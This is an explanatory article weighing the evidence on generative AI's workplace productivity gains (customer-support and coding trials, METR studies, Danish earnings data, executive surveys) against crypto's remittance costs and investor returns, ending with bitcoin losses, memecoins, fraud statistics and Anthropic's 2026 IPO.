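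Design choices can still bias the results of a randomized trial. Bennett and colleagues excluded the tasks that the strongest AI model solved at the first attempt, which will make AI look less useful than it is. They also gave AI to every employee without coding skills and assumed that those employees would have completed no tasks without it. This will overstate AI's usefulness if any of them could have completed a task alone.

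### What it costs to send $200

Crypto has almost no evidence of this kind. Researchers gave MIT students bitcoin and used a lottery only to decide who had to wait for it. They recorded whether students kept the coins, not whether anyone was better off for having them. The nearest equivalent is a comparison of what it costs to send money abroad.

The World Bank, which tracks these prices, put the average cost of sending $200 at about 6.5%, or $13, in early 2025. Banks were the most expensive, and online services cost less than the average. Crypto's promoters often compare this average with the network fee for a stablecoin transfer, which can be a few cents, but that fee doesn't cover buying the stablecoins or converting them to the local cash that recipients usually need. The table's fees of 1% for buying the coins, 10 cents for sending them and 3% for cashing out are invented. The 8.5% is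 the average charge that Alvarez and colleagues reported for bitcoin cash machines outside El Salvador's scheme.

| How the $200 travels | Total cost | Share of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average remittance service | $13.00 | 6.5% |
| Stablecoin, and the recipient spends it without converting | $2.10 | 1.1% |
| Stablecoin, and the recipient pays 3% to get cash | $8.04 | 4.0% |
| Stablecoin, and the recipient pays 8.5% to get cash | $18.92 | 9.5% |

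Whether crypto is cheaper therefore depends mostly on the last step. In a 2023 paper, Adams, Lader and colleagues estimated that blockchain transfers could cut the cost of remittances by up to 80%. They estimated what a transfer could cost and did not record what migrants had paid. Several of them worked for Circle, which issues a large stablecoin, or for the crypto exchange Uniswap. The World Bank's average also includes expensive banks, so someone who already uses a cheap app would save less than the table suggests.

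A low price may not be enough to get people to use a tool, either. El Salvador's wallet charged nothing for remittances, but digital wallets carried less than 2% of them in early 2022.

### Customer support

The best-known workplace study of generative AI is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Some agents got the tool months before others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, since managers may have had reasons for choosing who went first, but a general improvement that affected everyone at once can't explain a difference between the two groups.

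According to the summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), customer service agents with the assistant resolved 14% to 15% more issues per hour, and novices resolved 34% more. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Average customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved barely changed, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), so the agents weren't simply rushing customers.

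The likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action*, a study of a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, finds signs that AI can disrupt top performers' routines. Employers with many new recruits should therefore expect more from such a tool than employers with a settled, skilled team.

Trials like these tend to be short. In August 2024 Alibaba tested a more independent AI agent, which handled customers' chats itself while staff supervised, on 647 workers and about 680,000 chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the test lasted 17 days and that the company gave the agent to everyone the next day. That left no comparison group, so the experiment can't show whether any gain lasted a year.

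### Programmers

Programming has the most trials, and their results conflict. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomized trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with access to an early assistant that suggested the next lines of code completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more.

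In a smaller trial, programmers had to use a code library that was new to them, some with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and some without. The assisted group took 23 minutes and the others 25, a difference that chance could explain, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. The assistant could have written complete solutions, but some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to it.

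METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial to find a loss. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, so that each person's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

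The developers in that trial knew their code extremely well and used the tools of that spring. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result is firm, since the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one.

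METR doesn't trust the new figures, because developers kept some of their work out of the random assignment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and METR thinks the real gain was probably larger than it measured. The developers' expectations aren't strong evidence of this, since those in the first trial had also been sure that AI was helping them. But developers in the second trial had several more months of experience and much better tools.

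*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks they had predicted it would shorten substantially. This suggests that their expectations were at least in the right direction.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) follows Microsoft's rollout of two newer agents in early 2026. According to AlgeriaTech, engineers who used them produced about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program). The increase was over 50% for those who used the agents at least five days a week and about 15% for those who used them three days. Much of that difference may come from the engineers, because someone with a lot of code to write that month will open the tool every day and would submit more changes even without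 it.

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make ads in teams with either another person or an AI agent. The teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, with better text. But each of those teams had only one human worker, so they made three ads for every four made by a two-person team. The agent was useful, but it added fewer ads than a second person would have.

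### Faster is not the same as more valuable

The largest estimates of gains come from workers' own reports. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

The two answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The work is ten times as fast, but the researcher would never have spent ten hours on a chart worth only about two hours' effort, so the hour produced about twice its usual value. For this reason Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that comparing actual working time with the time the same work would take without AI exaggerates the productivity gain.

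### From code to finished software

A team can write far more code without producing much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, using Microsoft's internal records to see when each one adopted an AI tool. It matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by 2026 a developer who seemed not to use AI might well have been using it privately. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

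| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The study isn't a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a big project. The researchers checked for that by running the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

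Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when to release it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one input can replace another. At zero it can't replace it at all, as an extra left shoe can't replace a right one. A simplified version of their model with equal weights, where C is the amount of code and R the amount of human review, gives

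output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × R⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If C and R both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26%, and no amount of further code will take it any higher unless people also review more, or AI takes over some of the reviewing.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or customers haven't found them yet. Marketplace data don't include software that companies write for themselves, which may matter a good deal. In a McKinsey survey from the same spring, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying a piece of software because it could build its own with coding agents.

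### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI made workers much more productive, we might expect their pay or working hours to change eventually. Denmark is a good place to look for this, because researchers can link survey answers to official earnings records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect, such as accounting, software development and teaching. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch.

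Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. They found the same for people who used a chatbot every day and for people who reported large gains. In an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), they estimated the average time saved at 3%, a little over an hour in a 37-hour Danish week.

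However, pay is a poor measure of productivity. If an accountant finishes more work and the employer keeps the benefit, the accountant's pay doesn't change. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so their hours wouldn't change either. The records also stop before coding agents came into wide use. The study is strong evidence that chatbots hadn't changed Danish workers' incomes in two years, but much weaker evidence that they hadn't changed output.

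Chatbot users were slightly more likely to move to a new occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. But too few moved to raise the average, and people who change jobs often get a raise anyway.

### What executives see

Company executives also report little effect from AI so far. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of firms reported no effect on employment over the previous three years and 89% reported none on labor productivity, according to People Matters, a trade publication. Yotzov and colleagues found that the same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

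Executives' forecasts of this kind have been poor. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's latest survey of 1,719 people, taken in May and June. Only 14% said AI had shrunk their organization's workforce in the past year, while 32% had expected this a year earlier.

In the same survey, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added to their organization's operating profit. Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39% the year before, so the share hadn't grown even though more companies were using AI widely. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its value as significant.

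Some of the other 63% will have broken even on AI and others won't have known, so the 37% doesn't mean that AI lost money for everyone else. Most respondents can't measure AI's share of profit and are giving an impression. That also makes the 80% doubtful, because METR's developers were just as confident when they were slower.

### Why a gain at the desk may not reach the accounts

The simplest reason is that people don't use the tools for very long. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If that time covers work that would otherwise have taken two hours, each of them saves half an hour, or 1.25% of a 40-hour week. In a firm of 800 people with a payroll of $60 million, saving half an hour each adds up to the working time of ten employees, worth $750,000 a year. But the saved time is spread across all 800 employees, so the firm can't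 simply cut ten jobs. Its profit rises only if employees use the extra half hour for something customers will pay for.

AI speeds up only part of a job, even for heavy users. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software. If coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project and AI halves the coding time, the project still takes 85 hours.

Checking the output uses up some of the remaining time saved. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey of people who use coding agents. Of the 67 who described what had lost them time, 49% mentioned output that was wrong or poor, often in ways that were hard to spot, and 18% mentioned verifying it, which sometimes took longer than the agent had saved. The extra work may also fall on other people. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, the software analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and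 found that individual gains had lasted, but that review time, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster. In Denmark, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said AI had given them new work, mostly dealing with students who had used one.

Running costs matter more now that firms use agents, which process far more text than chatbots do. One in five respondents to McKinsey's survey said these costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

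Reorganizing work is slow, which is partly why electricity and computers took many years to raise productivity. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41% of workers had tried a chatbot where the employer did nothing to promote it, and 93% where the employer encouraged it, supplied it and gave training. The most successful 6% of respondents in McKinsey's survey were about three times as likely as the rest to have fundamentally redesigned how they work. That group is only 92 respondents, who may work for better-run companies, and McKinsey sells advice on reorganizing. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) offers more support for the idea that the payoff depends on changes within the firm. It finds that investment in AI raises firms' productivity, and traces the gain to know-how that staff build up by working with it.

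Because of competition, customers can also end up with the whole gain. Suppose translation agencies charge $100 for a job that costs them $90, and AI cuts that cost to $70. One agency lowers its price to $80 to win business, and the others have to follow. Each agency still makes $10 a job, so none would report an effect on profit, but every customer saves $20. This is the usual result when all firms can buy the same tool. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovating companies had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, and that consumers had received most of the rest.

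### Are the gains overstated?

These explanations are convenient for anyone selling AI, because they mean the technology could be working well even when nobody can find the profit. A skeptic could argue more simply that the gains are small. People misjudge their own speed, and several of the trials took place inside companies that sell the tools or had already bought them. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, has estimated that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or about 0.7% in total.

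Self-reports are unreliable, so a claim that AI has made staff three times as productive deserves very little trust if it rests on asking them. The customer-support and coding-assistant studies counted finished work instead, and found gains of about 15% and 26%. The first METR trial doesn't disprove those gains, since it tested experts on code they already knew, and tools have changed a great deal since. It is still uncertain how much of a gain on one task carries over to the output of a whole firm. Demirer and colleagues' figures suggest that it could be a sixth or less, because a 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases. A 30% gain would still be large for most industries, but they may gain less, since software is the field where AI is most advanced.

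### What users would want for giving it up

If customers receive much of the benefit, company accounts won't fully show it. Economists can estimate this benefit, called consumer surplus, with a choice experiment that offers people money to give up a product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson published the results of one for generative AI in *The Wall Street Journal* in August 2025. They asked a sample of American adults to choose between keeping their AI tools and giving them up for a month in return for a payment, and varied the amount offered. The average user wanted $98.

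Over 12 months, this comes to $1,176 per user. About 82 million American adults were using the tools, for a total of about $96 billion. Collis and Brynjolfsson give $97 billion for 2024, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The leading AI companies earned about $7 billion from American users that year, so by this estimate users kept most of the value.

A few high values can pull the average well above what a typical user would accept to give up the tool. If five users would accept $10, $20, $40, $120 and $300, the average is $98 but the median is $40. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the $98 average doesn't show what OpenAI could charge. Some people may want the tool only because others have it. In a study of social media, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but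 would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Students and job applicants who feel they must use AI to keep up may likewise prefer that nobody used it.

There is no matching figure for crypto. The same experiment wouldn't work well with bitcoin, because an owner who refused to give it up for a month might only be expecting the price to rise. The closest result comes from Alvarez and colleagues, who found that the median Salvadoran respondent would have paid five cents to convert bitcoin into dollars.

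### Do 95% of company AI projects fail?

In August 2025 *Fortune* reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing, and people have kept citing the figure since. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project published that July. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had announced.

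The 5% success figure comes from a chart about AI tools built for a specific task. In that chart, 60% of organizations had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The headline failure rate therefore includes the 80% of organizations that never ran a pilot, half of which had only looked into such tools. Among those that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%.

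General-purpose chatbots did much better in the same chart. Half of the organizations had piloted them and 40% had put them into use, so four out of five pilots led to use. The report also found that staff at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work, which a count of official projects leaves out.

The standard for "success" was demanding but rather loose. A tool counted if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so one that saved everyone ten minutes a day might not have qualified. The researchers warned that their figures came from interviews rather than company accounts. The NANDA project also develops technology for connecting AI agents, and the report recommends tools that learn and remember, as such agents are meant to.

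The report's sample was small and not random, and most participants were describing projects from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Its claim that 95% of companies got no return is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's finding that 37% of respondents saw some effect on operating profit, even if many of those were guessing. The report does support a narrower claim, that in early 2025 most companies that tried to build AI into a specific process had not yet got much out of it.

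## Who gained and who lost by investing

People can benefit from a chatbot without owning shares in the company that runs it, and a company's investors can lose money even when its customers are satisfied. Workers' gains from using AI are therefore weak evidence of investors' returns. Investment returns matter even more for crypto, because most Americans who use it hold it as an investment.

### How buyers can lose while the price doubles

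Bitcoin and memecoins pay no interest or dividends, so whatever sellers take out must come from buyers, less fees. Suppose one person buys a coin at $10. The price climbs to $40, ten more people buy one each, and the price then falls to $20. The price has doubled since the first purchase, but the eleven buyers paid $410 for coins that are now worth $220, a loss of 46%. The first buyer is $10 ahead, the other ten are together $200 behind, and the people who sold them the coins have the $410.

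The 46% loss is a money-weighted return, which counts how much people put in at each price. It can also take account of time. If the first $10 went in two years ago and the other $400 one year ago, the yearly return r is the rate that satisfies

10 × (1 + r)² + 400 × (1 + r) = 220

which gives a loss of about 46% a year. Over the same two years the price rose by 41% a year.

Even the $220 exists only on paper, because the owners can't all sell at $20 unless enough new buyers turn up. Bitcoin's owners also need new buyers for the 450 coins that miners receive each day, because miners sell many of them to pay for electricity. If miners sold all 450 at $41,400 each, buyers would have to spend about $18.6 million a day to keep the price from falling.

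People who buy shares at too high a price can lose in the same way, but a company can also pay its shareholders from what its customers spend. If the eleven coins were shares that each paid $5 a year, their owners would collect $55 a year and recover the $190 loss in about three and a half years without selling. Young technology companies rarely pay dividends, though, so for now their shareholders also depend on later buyers.

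### What $1,000 of bitcoin became

Reuters' *Bitcoin down 13.8% at $41,399* (2026) gives bitcoin's price on the morning of 5 December 2026. The table shows what $1,000 of bitcoin bought on earlier dates was worth at that price.

| Date of purchase | Approximate price | Value on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | $1 | $41.4 million |
| August 2015 | $250 | $166,000 |
| December 2017 | $19,500 | $2,100 |
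| November 2021 | $69,000 | $600 |
| November 2022 | $16,000 | $2,600 |
| October 2025 | $126,000 | $330 |

Hardly anyone could have made the gain in the first row, because the largest percentage gains came when people had the least money invested. About five million bitcoins existed in February 2011, so at $1 each the whole market was worth about $5 million. At its peak in November 2021, it was worth about $1.3 trillion.

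The latest fall in Bitcoin's price was partly a result of progress in AI. According to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), the price had roughly halved since 4 November. The US National Security Agency had urged faster upgrades to encryption after AI models solved some very hard mathematical problems. Bitcoin relies on cryptography to stop people from spending coins that aren't theirs. American agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The price had already been falling since a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance in October.

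The $200 billion in EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Loses More Than $200 Billion as Bitcoin Falls 20%* (2026) is one day's fall in the total value of all cryptocurrencies, not the amount of their own money that investors lost. In the example above, the fall from $40 to $20 took $20 off the value of the first buyer's coin, which had cost only $10.

### How many users lost money

In *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (2022), Auer, Cornelli and colleagues at the BIS made the best-known estimate of how many people have lost money on bitcoin. They couldn't see anyone's trades, so they used data on downloads of more than 200 crypto exchange apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022, and assumed that people bought bitcoin when they first downloaded an app.

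If each user had bought bitcoin once, on the day of the download, 73% would have been losing money by October 2022, because they had joined when the price was above $20,000. If each had instead spent $100 in the month of the download and every month after, 81% would have been losing money, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 invested.

More people lost money when buying every month because early users went on buying as the price rose. Suppose someone spends $100 when the price is $10,000, and another $100 at each of $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. When the price falls to $20,000, the first purchase has doubled in value, but the $400 invested is worth about $323.

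The researchers also tested why so many people joined at high prices. New users tended to arrive about two months after the price rose, and nearly 40% of users were men under 35. To test whether rising prices attracted them, the team looked at two price falls with outside causes. In 2021 China cracked down on bitcoin mining and the price fell 39%. In early 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan, another mining center, was followed by a fall of 19%. In the rest of the world, the flow of new users slowed by 30% after the first fall and 15% after the second. Other tests suggest that new users also push the price up, so a rise can sustain itself for a while.

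In *Are Cryptos Different?* (2024), Kogan, Makarov and colleagues studied the records of customers of eToro, an online broker. Customers who tended to sell shares and gold after a price rise held on to their crypto after one. The researchers suspect that people take a rising crypto price as a sign that more of the public will adopt it, which would push the price up further. The Federal Reserve's surveys, however, show no lasting rise in payments with crypto.

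### What the estimate leaves out

Some people download an app and never buy anything, and others download several, so the study's 565 million downloads don't equal the number of investors. An outside estimate put the number of crypto owners in mid-2021 at just over 220 million. The simulation also assumes that nobody sold, so it misses people who bought at $30,000 and sold at $60,000, and those who panicked and sold at the bottom. It covers only bitcoin, although many people bought smaller tokens that fell further. It also treats everyone as having invested the same amount, so it estimates the share of people who lost money, not how much investors lost in total.

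Bank records support the general finding. The JPMorgan Chase Institute, the bank's research arm, studied customers' transfers to crypto exchanges for a 2022 report. Most had sent their money when prices were well above their level late that year, and lower-income customers tended to buy at higher prices than higher-income ones. The typical investor had put in less than a week's take-home pay.

The share of losers also depends heavily on the date of the calculation. In March 2024 bitcoin passed $69,000, the highest price in the BIS data. Everyone in the simulation who had bought once and held was then in profit, so the share of losers had fallen from 73% to zero. At the October 2025 peak, these buyers had even larger gains.

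By 5 December 2026 many of them were losing money again. Cabral (2026) reported in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow* that the price was the lowest since January 2024. Anyone still holding coins bought after that month, or near the 2021 peak, therefore had a loss. If the median user in the monthly simulation had stopped buying in October 2022, their average cost would have been about $38,400 a coin. Their $900 would now be worth about $970, an 8% gain in four years, which is less than inflation.

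### Who was selling

Auer and colleagues also found that on days when the price of Bitcoin rose, addresses holding less than one coin tended to add to their holdings, while addresses holding more than 100,000 coins tended to sell. They conclude that the market depended on new entrants, whose money let early investors cash out.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the estimate of losses. Changes in price explained less than 1% of the variation in these addresses' holdings, and addresses with between 1,000 and 100,000 coins showed no clear pattern. The few addresses with more than 100,000 coins mostly belong to exchanges, which store coins for many customers. Their balances may fall only because customers moved coins to their own wallets.

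A follow-up paper, *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), covers two crashes in 2022. The first came after the collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin that lost almost all its value in May, and the second after the exchange FTX failed in November. Both times, addresses with more than 1,000 coins reduced their holdings in the days around the collapse, while the smallest addresses added to theirs. Here too, exchanges' wallets could account for part of the shift.

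Bitcoin ownership was concentrated. Makarov and Schoar estimated that individual investors held 8.5 million bitcoins at the end of 2020, and that about 10,000 of those investors owned some five million of the coins.

### Can everyone win if the price keeps rising?

In *The distributional consequences of Bitcoin*, Bindseil and Schaaf (2025), economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) writing in their own names, argue that early holders would gain at other people's expense even if bitcoin's price rose forever. Bitcoin doesn't help the economy produce more, so if early holders sell some coins and spend the money on houses and cars, fewer goods are left for everyone else.

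The model has two equal groups, early investors and latecomers. Each owns half of the economy's real assets, such as houses and factories, which total 100 units. The early group also owns bitcoin worth 10 units, and its price rises 10% a year. Each year the early group sells the latecomers bitcoin equal to 2% of the gap between their holdings. The latecomers pay half the cost by consuming less and half by handing over real assets.

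Without the bitcoin sales, each group would at first consume 3 units a year. In the first year, the sales move about 0.1 units of consumption from the latecomers to the early group. Under Bindseil and Schaaf's formulas and values, the gap grows, and after 35 years the early group consumes about 3.9 units and the latecomers 2.1. The early group also owns about 61% of the real assets by then. The latecomers may not feel poor, because they hold bitcoin worth about 105 units, more than all the real assets. But the economy produces no more than at the start, so they could spend that wealth only if somebody else consumed less.

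Bitcoin's defenders reject the assumption that it produces nothing of value. Omid Malekan, whose reply Bindseil and Schaaf cite, argues that it benefits society even if it has not become the payment system its inventor described. *Challenging Bias in the ECB's Bitcoin Analysis* (2024), an article on the crypto news site Brave New Coin, reports that Murray Rudd, in his rebuttal, also accuses Bindseil and Schaaf's paper of bias and flawed assumptions. Internet Governance Project's *Digital assets series part 4 the European Central Banks attack on Bitcoin* (2024) mentions a suggestion that the ECB is clearing the way for its own digital euro.

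The ECB's interest in the matter is a reason to check the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The disagreement is about how useful bitcoin is. If it protects someone's savings from a failing currency or a hostile government, part of what latecomers pay buys a real service, and the transfer is smaller than in the model. But a price that rises 10% a year for 35 years ends up 28 times as high, and the value of the service would have to grow about as much to justify it. Bitcoin's use for payments and savings in poor countries might grow that fast, though the records so far show little sign of it.

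Bindseil and Schaaf treat technology shares differently from bitcoin because a new technology may raise output. If it does, shareholders who spend their gains compete for a larger supply of goods. If investors have misjudged the technology, the rise in share prices moves wealth from late buyers to early ones, much as bitcoin does.

Some households have cashed out crypto gains. Bindseil and Schaaf cite a study of American households by Darren Aiello and colleagues, who found that people spent more of each extra dollar of crypto wealth than of gains on shares, but less than of lottery winnings. Some bought homes, and house prices rose faster in counties where crypto wealth had grown, so families there that had never owned crypto would have had to pay more for a house.

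### Memecoins

With memecoins, money moves from late buyers to early ones much faster. Donald Trump launched one called TRUMP in January 2025, three days before returning to the presidency. It rose above $70 within two days and then lost most of its value. In May 2025 CNBC reported that, according to the blockchain data firm Chainalysis, about 764,000 wallets had lost money on the coin, while 58 had each made more than $10 million, for a total of about $1.1 billion.

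The coin's creators had collected about $320 million in trading fees, and companies linked to Trump kept 80% of the supply. The 764,000 wallets that lost money may belong to fewer people, since one person can have many wallets, and some may have recovered a little since. As a group, though, the coin's traders lost as much as its creators took.

### Fraud and theft

Some people lose money on crypto without ever investing, because criminals like to be paid in it. The FBI received reports of $9.3 billion in crypto-related losses in 2024, of which about $5.8 billion came from investment scams. These totals exclude losses that victims did not report.

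The Federal Reserve asked a broad sample of Americans about fraud, including victims who had not gone to the police. In 2025, 8% of adults experienced fraud that didn't involve a credit card, and 9% of those cases involved crypto. That is about one adult in 140, while 2% of adults used crypto for an ordinary payment or transfer.

| How the money moved | Share of victims with losses they did not recover | Median loss | Median loss after recovery |
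|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card | 31% | $300 | $0 |
| Bank wire or other electronic transfer | Nearly 40% | $2,000 | $100 |
| Payment apps such as Zelle and PayPal | 52% | $500 | $200 |
| Crypto | 65% | $1,200 | $900 |

The medians cover only people who initially lost money. Victims who paid by bank wire tended to lose the most at first, but the typical one got nearly all of it back. A crypto payment can't be reversed, and often no bank is involved that could trace it or compensate the victim. Irreversibility protects sellers from dishonest buyers, but it also helps thieves keep what they steal. The crypto figures come from a small number of respondents, and a quarter of all fraud victims named more than one payment method, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

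There is no matching survey of losses from fake AI investments. Criminals use AI to write messages and imitate voices, but victims of these scams might have paid by card, bank transfer or crypto, and would appear in the same table.

### Anthropic's listing

AI companies stayed private for years while their value multiplied, so ordinary investors had few ways to buy in early. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering totaled $93.5 billion, from 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Many news reports gave $81.3 billion, which leaves out 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Seven companies that do business with Anthropic, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of shares at the same price.

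The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. The next day they fell back to around $83 before closing at $88.91, as Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports. How well an investor had done by then depended on when they got in:

| Investor | Price per share | Gain or loss per share at $88.91 |
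|---|---|---|
| Employee with an average stock option | $2.91 | +$86.00 |
| Investor in the private round of May 2026 | About $58 | +$31 (53%) |
| Buyer in the IPO | $83.00 | +$5.91 (7%) |
| Buyer at the first day's close | $97.17 | −$8.26 (9%) |
| Buyer at the opening price | $111.50 | −$22.59 (20%) |

The May share price of $58 is an estimate. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, including shares that staff could still claim, up from $965 billion in May. Part of the increase is the new money the company raised in November. Excluding the new shares gives a May price of about $58, if both valuations counted shares in the same way.

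Cameron's report puts the company's value at more than $2 trillion during the first day and $1.27 trillion at the end of it. The share price fell only 13% between the opening and the close, and the gap between the two values also reflects differences in counting. The higher figure probably includes staff's unclaimed shares and the lower one probably excludes them.

Two days of trading is too little to judge whether $83 was a good price. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Newsweek that a first-day gain of 17% was about average for an American IPO and reflected the banks' skill more than demand for AI.

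### Where the gains went

Staff and founders did best. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so an employee with 10,000 options at $2.91 could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000 at the IPO price of $83. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other share awards, worth close to $250 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees in September, and by one estimate nearly all of them became millionaires on paper. Each of the seven founders has more than $20 billion.

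Early funds also did very well. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, invested $435 million in a stake now worth about $7 billion, 16 times as much. Kutcher had also talked up bitcoin in 2013, when it was still very cheap.

Anthropic received about 98% of the money from its IPO, because existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares. Zitron's term "exit liquidity" therefore doesn't describe the IPO's buyers very well. When someone buys a bitcoin, by contrast, all the money goes to the previous owner or a miner, and none of it funds a business.

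Zitron's description could still prove accurate later. Companies usually bar staff and early investors from selling shares for some months after an IPO, and when that period ends, many Anthropic shares could come onto the market. Their buyers would then pay earlier holders, as bitcoin's buyers do.

Some of the money Anthropic raised will also return to the investors who provided it. Zinner points out that Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of the shares, supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to help finance it. Google invested about $10 billion, but this cut the amount Anthropic could still request from Google from $20 billion to $10 billion. If a supplier buys $1 billion of shares and then receives $1 billion in orders, it has in effect accepted shares as payment. Such an investor may accept a lower return on the shares than an outsider would.

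Most of the money invested in Anthropic has come in at high prices, as it did with bitcoin. The company raised $65 billion in May 2026 and almost $118 billion in November, far more than in all its earlier years. People who invested small sums early have had very large percentage gains, but the money-weighted return for all investors depends mainly on how the shares perform from now on.

### Households and the AI losers

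SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares are a less direct investment in AI than Anthropic's, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

Many Americans will own both companies without choosing to. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, reports that index funds and workplace retirement accounts could soon hold Anthropic shares. An index fund buys every company on a list, usually in proportion to its market value. It can buy Anthropic only after the IPO, so people who save through it missed the growth that enriched the founders and the funds that invested early.

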